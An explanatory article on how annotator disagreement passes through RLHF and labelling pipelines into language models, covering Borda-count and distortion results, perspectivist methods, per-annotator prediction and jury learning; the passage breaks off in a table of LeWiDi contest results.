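# Annotator disagreement as signal: aligning language models to plural cultures

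## What is annotator disagreement, and how does it reach a language model?

Annotator disagreement occurs when annotators, the people who label, rate or compare material, give different answers about the same item. Annotators play a large part in making language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of writing. Its developers then show annotators samples of its answers, ask which are better, and use the judgements to adjust how the model replies. When annotators disagree, either someone has to choose whose judgement the model will follow, or a formula determines this by default.

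Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and sometimes because they want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users would like a reply that affirms their faith and the support it offers. Another would like a secular reply, such as one saying that healing takes time. A developer who asks both groups which reply is better will get different answers, and more careful data collection will not change this, because nobody has misread the message or clicked the wrong button.

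### From judgements to model behaviour

The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps.

First, annotators see a prompt with two or more possible answers and say which they prefer. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which the developers still reduced to a simple choice before training. The recorded choices are called preference data. They cover only the answers annotators were shown, so if the model never writes a religious reply to the grieving user, no annotator can prefer one.

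The second step is aggregation, which combines several judgements into one. If five annotators compared the same pair of answers, the developers may take a majority vote. If only one annotator saw each pair, the judgements are still pooled, because many people's choices go into one training set as though a single person had made them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either rely on a single annotator or keep only a consensus label. It also cites an analysis of two datasets with several judgements per example, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples.

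Third, the developers fit a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small addition that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They adjust it until the answers that annotators chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. Developers use a reward model because it can score answers that no annotator has seen.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same preference data, so whatever happened to disagreement in the first two steps carries over.

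Lambert describes RLHF as now one component among several in this later training. Other methods reward a model for passing automatic checks, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem, and annotators' tastes hardly matter there. Language models also make many of the comparisons that people once made, and Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest models. It is therefore hard to establish from outside how much human disagreement reaches any particular commercial chatbot.

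### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write u(a) for the score of answer a and u(b) for the score of answer b. The probability that an annotator prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score places an answer relative to its rivals without measuring whether it is any good.

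Fitting the reward model means inferring scores from annotators' choices. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability of the annotator's choice under the current scores and takes its negative logarithm as the loss. This loss is −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The procedure then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. Scoring the rejected response far above the chosen one produces a large loss, while a near-tie produces a much smaller one whichever response the annotator chose.

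The formula assumes that all annotators judge answers on the same scale. As Lambert puts it, each item has a latent strength, and annotators' choices are a noisy reflection of it. The formula allows for choices that vary, especially when two answers are close in quality, but not for an annotator who weighs the answers by a different standard from everyone else. It also places all scores on a line, so if most choices favour a over b and most favour b over c, then most must favour a over c.

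Suppose that 100 annotators compare a secular reply to the grieving user with a religious one, and 70 choose the secular reply. If the reward model is trained on all 100 choices, the best-fitting gap between its scores for the two replies is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. That gap fits 100 undecided people who would each choose the secular reply seven times in ten, and it fits equally well if 70 people always prefer the secular reply and 30 always prefer the religious one. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't receive information about who made each choice. Taking a majority vote before training would remove even the 70–30 split, leaving a single preference for the secular reply.

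The last step of training makes matters worse for the 30. The secular reply scores higher in every conversation, so the reward pushes the language model towards that reply every time instead of seven times in ten. If a user mentions going to church, both models can take that into account, but the bare message gives them no such information.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) called the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity and mood, and also the instructions if some annotators had to look for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They proved that fitting a single score despite hidden context implicitly treats the judgements as votes and ranks answers by a known voting rule, the Borda count.

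### From error to variation

The idea that disagreement is noise around one right answer is much older than language models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave it its classic statistical form. The paper addressed a problem from medicine in which several observers fill in a patient's record, all of them make errors, and nobody has the true answer.

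Their method starts from a guess at the true answers, which can be as crude as a majority vote. Taking that guess as correct, it estimates how often each observer reports one thing when the truth is another. It then re-estimates the true answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, trace a long line of later models to this one. All of them assume a single hidden label for each item and attribute departures from it to the annotators or to the difficulty of the task. That is reasonable for a fact about a patient, but in the case of the grieving user, the same procedure would treat the majority's taste as the true answer and assign the religious minority a high error rate.

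Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement carries information. They gave online workers medical sentences and asked what relation each sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another described how people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War. For antibiotics and typhus in that sentence, workers split between "treats" and "prevents", since it suggests a relation without stating one. A single gold label for each sentence would have made the two look equally clear.

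Two of the usual remedies for disagreement, more detailed guidelines and expert annotators, disappointed Aroyo and Welty. More detailed guidelines raised agreement without improving the labels, because they forced annotators into choices they did not think valid. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and sometimes marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even though the sentence did not express it. Aroyo and Welty still labelled workers as low quality if those workers kept departing from the crowd and resembled nobody else in it. Their general thesis, that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics, goes well beyond what sentences about typhus can support. The experiments do establish that unclear language affects how annotators vote. But the grieving user's message is clear, and people disagree about the reply for other reasons.

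Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used the term "human label variation" to cover both cases. It means plausible variation between annotators, whether it comes from ambiguous material, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion or several options being correct. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid. The term excludes slips of attention, although these are hard to tell from considered judgements in practice. On this account, a majority vote is harmless for deciding whether a picture contains a bird but harmful for deciding whether a comment is toxic. Plank traced the harm through the data, the models trained on it and the tests used to judge those models.

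By then a research programme called perspectivism had formed around the same complaint. It holds that datasets, training and evaluation should keep individual annotators' judgements. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguished two versions. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels for each item but may later reduce them to one, while under strong perspectivism they keep all the labels when they train or test a model. The simplest way to keep them is to include an item in the training set once for each label it received. A related method uses soft labels, which replace the single answer with the share of annotators who chose each option, such as 0.7 secular and 0.3 religious. The paper also applied the argument beyond matters of taste, citing the grading of ovarian cancer slides, where one study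 found agreement between raters of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Later writers have changed the distinction between weak and strong perspectivism. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) stays close to the original and defines the weak form as collecting and analysing individual labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes the two by belief. Under its definition, weak perspectivists think that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, which makes Dawid and Skene's method weakly perspectivist. The older definition, based on practice, is easier to apply because anyone can check whether a dataset keeps individual labels and whether a model was trained and tested on them, whereas we often have to guess what their makers believe.

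Some recent work still treats disagreement as noise. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training a commercial chatbot, treats labels from a single reviewer as too noisy for judging progress and takes the consensus of several reviewers as stable ground truth. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in which common annotation practices treat disagreement as a technical fault. Xu, Santosh and Plank, by contrast, want developers to preserve variation as an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model's accuracy, which is a position about what models are for that no experiment could settle.

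Coyne's analysis helps explain why these camps misunderstand each other by distinguishing three roles for annotators. Annotators may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. Disagreement is then noise, and a majority vote will often do. Annotators may instead provide evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, a majority vote is again defensible, but if it concerns what a community thinks, the 70–30 split is itself the finding. Or annotators may have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the model should behave, and how to combine their votes is then a question of fairness. Coyne finds that published work often doesn't state which role its annotators have.

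### Values across countries

Much of the research on cultural disagreement takes its measure of values from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of people around the world. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two main dimensions in the answers. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. The Inglehart-Welzel map plots each country on these two axes. The grieving user's two replies lie towards opposite ends of the first axis.

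Each country's point on the map is an average, which hides differences among its people. Zhang and colleagues, who also introduced the Community Alignment preference dataset, used the map's axes to compare people within countries. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and picked a favourite among four replies, two of which the researchers had chosen to represent opposite ends of a value dimension. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Participants chose between chatbot replies rather than answering the World Values Survey, so the results do not test the map directly. They do mean that two Brazilian annotators can differ more than the average Brazilian and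 the average Italian, and that an annotator's nationality is a poor substitute for asking what the annotator values.

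## What is lost when conflicting judgements are averaged?

Preference data seldom record what an annotator values. A typical entry holds a prompt, two answers and the annotator's choice, so the annotator's religion, income and politics are hidden context. A reward model trained on these data still gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what that score measures when annotators want different things.

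### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In their model, each answer has a utility, a number for how much a person gains from it, which depends on both the answer and the hidden context. Each annotator chooses the answer with the higher utility and picks at random between equals. Because the developers pool everyone's choices, they learn only P(a preferred to b), the share of annotators who chose a over b. The Borda count of an answer is the average of these shares:

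BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The name comes from an election rule in which voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

A Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. Fitting adjusts each answer's score until the predicted number of wins, over all its comparisons, matches the number annotators gave it. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which rivals it beat or who preferred it. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real preference data fall short of this ideal, so a particular reward model may depart from the Borda order.

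### Strong and weak preferences look alike

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Perhaps 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. The example doesn't include utilities, so the ones below are hypothetical.

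| Answer | Utility to high-income students (80%) | Utility to low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Average utility is 2 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0.8 if it doesn't. But the best-fitting reward model scores leaving the grant out higher, by ln(80/20), or about 1.39, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. If the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student instead of 10, the annotators would make the same choices and the reward model would be the same.

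The fitted scores do rank answers by average utility if people's deviations have the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. A person's deviation is their utility for an answer minus the average utility for that answer. (The proof also needs a technical assumption that small differences between deviations can occur.) Random slips of judgement may well satisfy the main condition. The Pell Grant case does not, because low-income students have far more at stake in the answer that mentions the grant. For that answer, the deviations are +8 for low-income students and −2 for the others, while for the answer that leaves it out they are −0.8 and +0.2.

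Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from annotators' anonymous choices between answers, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two imaginary populations, in both of which answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Exactly half the annotators choose b in each population, so an algorithm gets the same data and must give the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them. The theorem covers only anonymous choices, so it leaves open what a developer could learn by asking people how much they care or by recording who they are.

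Another of their results shows why the strength of people's preferences is lost. An answer's Borda count is its average percentile when each person ranks all the possible answers. A person's first choice therefore contributes the same amount whether it would change their life or they like it only slightly better than the rest.

### A compromise can beat the majority's favourite

In the Pell Grant case the Borda count agrees with the majority, but with three or more answers the two can differ. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank a over b over c, and 40% rank b over c over a. For the grieving user, a might be a secular reply, b a general one with a brief mention of faith, and c a wholly religious one. Since 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c, a wins both of its majority votes. Everyone prefers b to c. Averaged over its two rivals, each answer's share is:

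- a: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- b: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- c: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

So b gets the highest score. If we set a's score to 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives b about 0.31 and c about −1.24. These scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, but 60% actually prefer a to b.

This may be a good outcome. If the majority only slightly prefers the secular reply and the others strongly dislike it, the compromise has the higher average utility. But the comparisons can't establish that, and b leads only if the developers collect comparisons with c. Otherwise, a wins. The Borda count also doesn't reliably favour the answer with the higher average utility when it departs from the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which three answers have average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, and majority votes rank them in that same order. The best answer wins 60% of its comparisons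 with each rival, but the runner-up wins 90% of its comparisons with the weakest, which gives the runner-up the highest Borda count.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example above, the 60% want a but get b. If they all claim to prefer c to b, b's average share falls from 0.7 to 0.4, c's rises to 0.5, and a wins with 0.6. It would be enough for slightly more than a third of them to do this. They have to misreport only their preference between b and c, which would be hard to detect because it looks like an ordinary difference in taste.

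*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats data collection as mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants pursue their own ends. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the other annotators report. A weaker version allows a small gain. Annotators may have an incentive to misreport without acting on it. A paid annotator who sees random pairs and doesn't know how others are voting has little opportunity to manipulate the result. An organised group rating a public chatbot's answers would have more.

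### How far can average utility fall?

The impossibility theorem leaves open how bad the outcome can get. It also assumes that people always choose the answer they like better, but some noise in their choices would help, because the choices would then carry some information about how strongly people feel. If each student in the Pell Grant example followed the Bradley-Terry formula individually, high-income students would choose the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, because they care little, while low-income students would almost always choose the answer that mentions it. The overall share for leaving the grant out would fall from 80% to 58%, which is still a majority.

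Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, built their analysis on this kind of noise. They defined the distortion of a training method as the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user prefers a to b with probability

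σ(β × (u(a) − u(b)))

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry loss and β sets how reliably choices follow utility. When β is 4.6, a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time.

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large. At β = 4.6 it is about 2.34, so users could end up with 43% of the attainable average. The proof again relies on populations that look alike. Imagine that 2.3% of users gain 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 97.7% gain nothing from it and 0.01 from each of the others. The formula turns the majority's faint preferences into small but numerous departures from an even split, and these exactly offset the minority's near-certain choices. Every comparison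 comes out at 50–50. Nothing in the data marks out the special answer, although its average utility is more than twice that of any other.

Standard RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues placed its distortion between roughly β and a multiple of β² when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual penalty, it can grow exponentially in β. Their example has three answers, one of which, c, appears in nearly all the comparisons. Most users like c best and slightly prefer a to b, but a tiny minority loves b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority's votes give b a few more wins against c than a gets, so the reward model scores b above a. This ranking does harm because the starting model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps c rare, so training leads the model to produce b instead of a. In their analysis, direct preference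 optimization has the same flaw. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses head-to-head results instead of scores, achieves the best possible bound.

The exponential result depends on annotators comparing answers that are very different from those the starting model writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the language model trains on them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth summarise the finding in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). They report that distortion grows only in proportion to β if both answers in every comparison come independently from the starting model and the data are unlimited. The best possible method has the same order of growth, though the exact distortion may differ. Developers break the first condition if they reuse comparisons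 of another model's answers, but can meet it by collecting fresh comparisons of their own model's answers.

All of these figures are worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on real tastes, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, gave each method one simulated comparison per person, and used its output to set how often each coffee was served. They then measured distortion for whichever of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, fared worst. Nash learning, which served everybody the coffees in the same proportions, had an average worst-group distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees equally often without learning anything. The learned proportions raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. When the proportions could vary with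 group membership, the average worst-group distortion fell to 1.08.

These losses are much smaller than the theory allows, partly because the experiment had only four options and every mixture had to stay fairly close to equal serving. The researchers picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average. Even so, in this experiment a method that is optimal for the population as a whole left the worst-off group further from that group's own best mixture than no learning at all did.

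### What majority labels hide

In labelling tasks, the loss usually comes earlier, when developers take a majority vote. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) examined how this affects sexism detection in Arabic, using 6,731 YouTube comments in the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. More than two in five of the comments with a majority label of "sexist" had a dissenting vote.

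Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. The researchers hid 450 clear-cut comments among the others, and each annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. When a comment reappeared in a later batch, annotators repeated their earlier judgement 93% of the time on average. Yet one Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%. They seem to have used different thresholds for sexism, although the clear-cut comments can't confirm what each threshold was.

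GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and two smaller Arabic models trained on the majority labels were wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. But a randomly chosen annotator would also disagree with the majority on one in three contested comments, and many of the models' "errors" on these comments match the dissenting annotator's judgement. Bazaid and Zubiaga found 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had the majority label "not sexist". On 14 of them, one of the three annotators had chosen "sexist".

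A single accuracy score also hid the fact that the models made opposite mistakes. On a measure that gives the two classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and AraBERT, the better of the two smaller models, scored 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while the smaller models missed sexism without open insults, such as statements that a wife's duty is obedience. For a moderator these are very different failures. The single score is partly to blame for hiding them, because keeping the individual votes would not have exposed them all. Among the comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 concerned religion or modesty, and all three annotators had agreed that 23 of those were not sexist.

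Training on soft labels instead of majority labels had mixed results. In most tests, the smaller models' predictions moved closer to the annotators' split on contested comments but further from their shared judgement on unanimous ones. No model reliably identified which comments people would disagree about. Three annotators per dialect are also too few to show much about how a whole country judges sexism. The researchers deliberately oversampled comments likely to be sexist, so the 34.1% is not a rate for YouTube in general.

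### The case for aggregation

The same study contains good evidence for majority votes. Individual annotators made occasional mistakes on the 450 clear-cut comments, but the majority label was right on every one. It was also slightly more stable than the individual labels when comments were repeated. We should expect this if errors are independent. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. This reasoning applies only when there is a right answer and the annotators don't all tend to make the same mistakes. In those cases, keeping every dissenting vote as a perspective would mostly preserve errors.

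Ignoring intensity has advantages too. In the Pell Grant example, we sympathize with the minority because we know their need is real. But adding up utilities in the same way would let a few people who passionately want a chatbot to insult others outweigh a large majority who mildly object. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Average utility also requires a common scale on which one person's 10 means ten times another person's 1, and there is no agreed way to establish one. If developers asked people how strongly they felt, anyone could exaggerate. Counting each person's ranking equally limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating, but it neglects those who have more at stake. Gölz and colleagues, who use average utility as their measure, call it necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

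Often someone has to make a single decision. A moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up, and the grieving user gets one reply. Averaging, voting or some other rule has to combine the judgements at that point, but they need not be combined earlier. A platform that stores all three annotators' votes can remove a comment when two of them call it sexist, send two-to-one cases to a human reviewer, or change the threshold later. If it stored only the majority label, it would have to pay for the annotation again to do either of the last two.

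## How can a model predict individual annotators, and who then sits on the jury?

A platform can keep every annotator's vote, but only on the comments those annotators saw. The same people can't label every new comment, so a model has to predict how they would disagree. Some methods predict only how the votes would split, while others predict how a particular annotator would vote.

### Learning from unaggregated labels

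Soft labels need the least information. Developers train a model to give each label k a probability p(k) that matches q(k), the share of annotators who chose it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, summed over the possible labels:

loss = −Σ q(k) × log p(k)

If three of five annotators call a comment sexist, the loss is smallest, about 0.67, when the model gives "sexist" a probability of 60%. At 90%, the loss rises to 0.98. A majority label would set the target q to 1 instead of 0.6, and training would push the model towards certainty. Including the comment once for each of its five labels gives the same average loss as using 0.6 as the target.

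This method requires several labels per item but no record of who gave them. Three annotators give only a crude estimate, since the share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. The model also can't learn whether the same people dissent from one comment to the next.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of who gave each label. They argued that majority votes make training data inconsistent. If a phrase appears in two posts and different annotators judge them, the majority can label one post hate speech and the other not, even though every annotator was consistent. They tested alternatives to majority voting on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which a pool of 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not.

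In the most successful design tested, a text model called BERT turns a post into 768 numbers, and a small final layer for each annotator, called a "head", turns those numbers into that annotator's predicted label. Each post trains the shared text model and the heads of only the annotators who labelled it. The 18 heads then vote on how to classify a new post. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms, the heads' majority vote scored 59.5 against the annotators' majority label, while a model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long as training the heads and scored only 53.5, because each model learned from only one person's labels.

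Disagreement among the heads also indicates when the result is less reliable. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured how evenly the heads split, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 0.25 for a tie. The average was 0.05 when the majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, so a moderator could review the posts on which the heads disagree.

But each head needs many labels to train on. The Gab annotators supplied about 4,800 each on average. In a second dataset, of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. The heads scored higher than the majority-label model on only two of the six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, they scored higher on four, although the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

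Many crowdsourced datasets have thousands of annotators with a few dozen labels each. An annotator embedding suits them better, because it reduces what the model must learn about each person to a short list of numbers. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as

p(y | h, e) = softmax(φ(h, e))

where y is the label, h represents the text, e is the annotator's embedding, φ is a learned function that combines them, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. A head for a yes-or-no question has about 1,500 adjustable numbers per annotator if it sits on BERT, while an embedding might have 32. People who label alike tend to end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to improve its predictions for another.

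Embeddings require a stable identifier for each annotator and at least a few labels from everyone. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that a few labels on highly controversial texts were enough for a personalised model to clearly beat one that treats everyone alike. Texts that everyone judges the same way would reveal little about how annotators differ.

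Another way to cope with sparse labels is to pool annotators who agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* with only anonymous identifiers and enough overlap between annotators to compare them. They calculated each pair's agreement on the items both had labelled, then used a standard clustering algorithm to group annotators with high agreement. Each cluster's label for an item was the majority vote of its members, and a model learned to predict these labels instead of the individuals'. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts labelled for sentiment, one of the 11 annotators had contributed 7,982 labels and another only 676. Clustering reduced the 11 annotators to three groups, though the smallest still had only 1,266 labels.

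Belay and colleagues trained one model per cluster, and the combined predictions beat those from one model per annotator on 11 of 15 datasets. Their comparison with majority voting is less convincing. On the Pidgin posts, the best clustered model scored 71.8 and the majority-label model 23.5. But a model that called every post negative would score about 23.7, so the majority-label model probably failed to learn the task. They also graded every method against majority labels, so the scores can't show whether clustering preserves minority views.

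The newest method puts some of an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt instead of training a component for each annotator. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model ten examples labelled by one annotator and asked how that person would label a new item. Repeating this for each annotator and pooling the answers produces a soft label. The method needs a handful of texts labelled by each annotator, and new annotators can join without retraining the model.

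### Jury learning

Even if a model can predict each annotator, someone still has to decide which predictions count. The 18 heads in the Gab experiment have one vote each, so the outcome reflects whoever the developers happened to recruit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. The person deploying a classifier decides which kinds of people fill the jury's seats, and the system predicts how such a jury would rule.

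The dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). There were 17,280 annotators, most of whom had rated about 20 comments. The dataset also included their gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

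Gordon and colleagues treated the task like recommending films, where a service uses a viewer's past ratings and those of similar viewers to predict how that viewer would rate a film. Unlike most films, a new comment has no ratings, so the model has to work from its text. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a content embedding. The system joins this to embeddings for the annotator and the annotator's groups, and feeds them all into a Deep and Cross Network, a design from recommender systems.

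The "cross" part of the network multiplies its inputs together, so it can represent, for example, an annotator who is lenient in general but strict about comments on religion. The "deep" part is an ordinary neural network that can pick up less regular combinations. For someone with few ratings, the group embeddings provide an initial estimate, and the annotator embedding captures how that person's ratings differ from it. The network outputs a predicted rating for one annotator and one comment.

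To compose a jury, the user fills in a sheet for each of, say, twelve seats. A sheet can be as broad as "woman" or as narrow as "Black conservative woman", and it can also name a particular annotator. For each seat, the system randomly draws a real annotator who fits the sheet and predicts that person's rating. It averages the twelve ratings, then draws new juries to the same specification until it has 100 averages, and takes their median as the verdict. If the model is badly wrong about a few annotators, the error distorts the averages of the juries they sit on but barely moves the median, while an error that affects most annotators in the same way shifts the median too.

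Suppose that a comment under a news story tells a politician to go home and look after her children. A moderator has reserved six seats for women and six for men. Three of the 100 juries might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Jury | Predicted ratings, women | Predicted ratings, men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 0.4, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9, 1.6 | 0.2, 1.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.9, 1.2, 2.4, 0.8, 1.7, 1.0 | 0.6, 1.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.10 |
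| C | 0.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.5, 1.6, 1.3 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 1.0, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85 |

The median of these averages is 0.95, just below the rating for "slightly toxic" (1), so the comment stays up. The system also reports how many juries would have ruled the other way, so the moderator can see that this is a close case. In Jury B, only six of the twelve members rate the comment at 1 or more, but the average is above 1 because some of them object strongly. Unlike a vote, averaging therefore partly reflects how strongly people feel. When annotators have given only yes-or-no labels, each jury takes a majority vote instead.

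The moderator can then ask for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. If p(k) is the number of seats that group k has now and p\*(k) the number it would have, the system minimises

Σ (p(k) − p\*(k))²

subject to there still being twelve seats and the average rating passing 1. Suppose that the predicted ratings average 1.3 for women and 0.6 for men. Six of each gives 0.95, while seven women and five men give 1.01. Moving a single seat is enough, so the verdict depends heavily on how the moderator composed the jury. The composition can also vary with the subject. Gordon and colleagues give the example of reserving half the seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo.

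On 5,000 new comments, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model, which predicts the same rating for everyone. The improvement was larger for Black annotators, whose ratings the standard model predicted poorly. Their error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, while the error for Asian annotators fell from 0.83 to 0.62. Predicting individual ratings also gave better estimates of the average rating. On 550 comments with ten annotators each, the error in predicting the average was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

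Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for a hypothetical platform, and Gordon and colleagues could analyse 16 of these. Taken as a jury, the original annotators were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Gordon and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.62 for the annotators who filled these seats, compared with 1.05 for the standard model. The juries reversed the standard model's decision on about 14% of comments, which tended to be those that annotators disagreed on more.

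Some of that 14% may come from the new prediction model rather than from choosing different people, because the comparison changed both the model and the jury's composition. Testing the new model with the original jury composition would have separated the two effects. The figure also cannot show that the reversed decisions were better, because the approach assumes there is no correct answer to check them against.

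*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) introduced a model that also predicts individual annotators, using their demographics to combine several specialised sub-networks. It matched or beat the jury learning model on every dataset tested, including for annotators absent from the training data, and trained in about half the time.

### How good are the predictions?

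The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) contest gives research teams the same unaggregated data and compares their predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict each annotator's label, the distribution of labels for each item, or both. The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

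| What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Individual labels: best / baseline | Distributions: best / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 / 0.239 | 0.746 / 1.170 |
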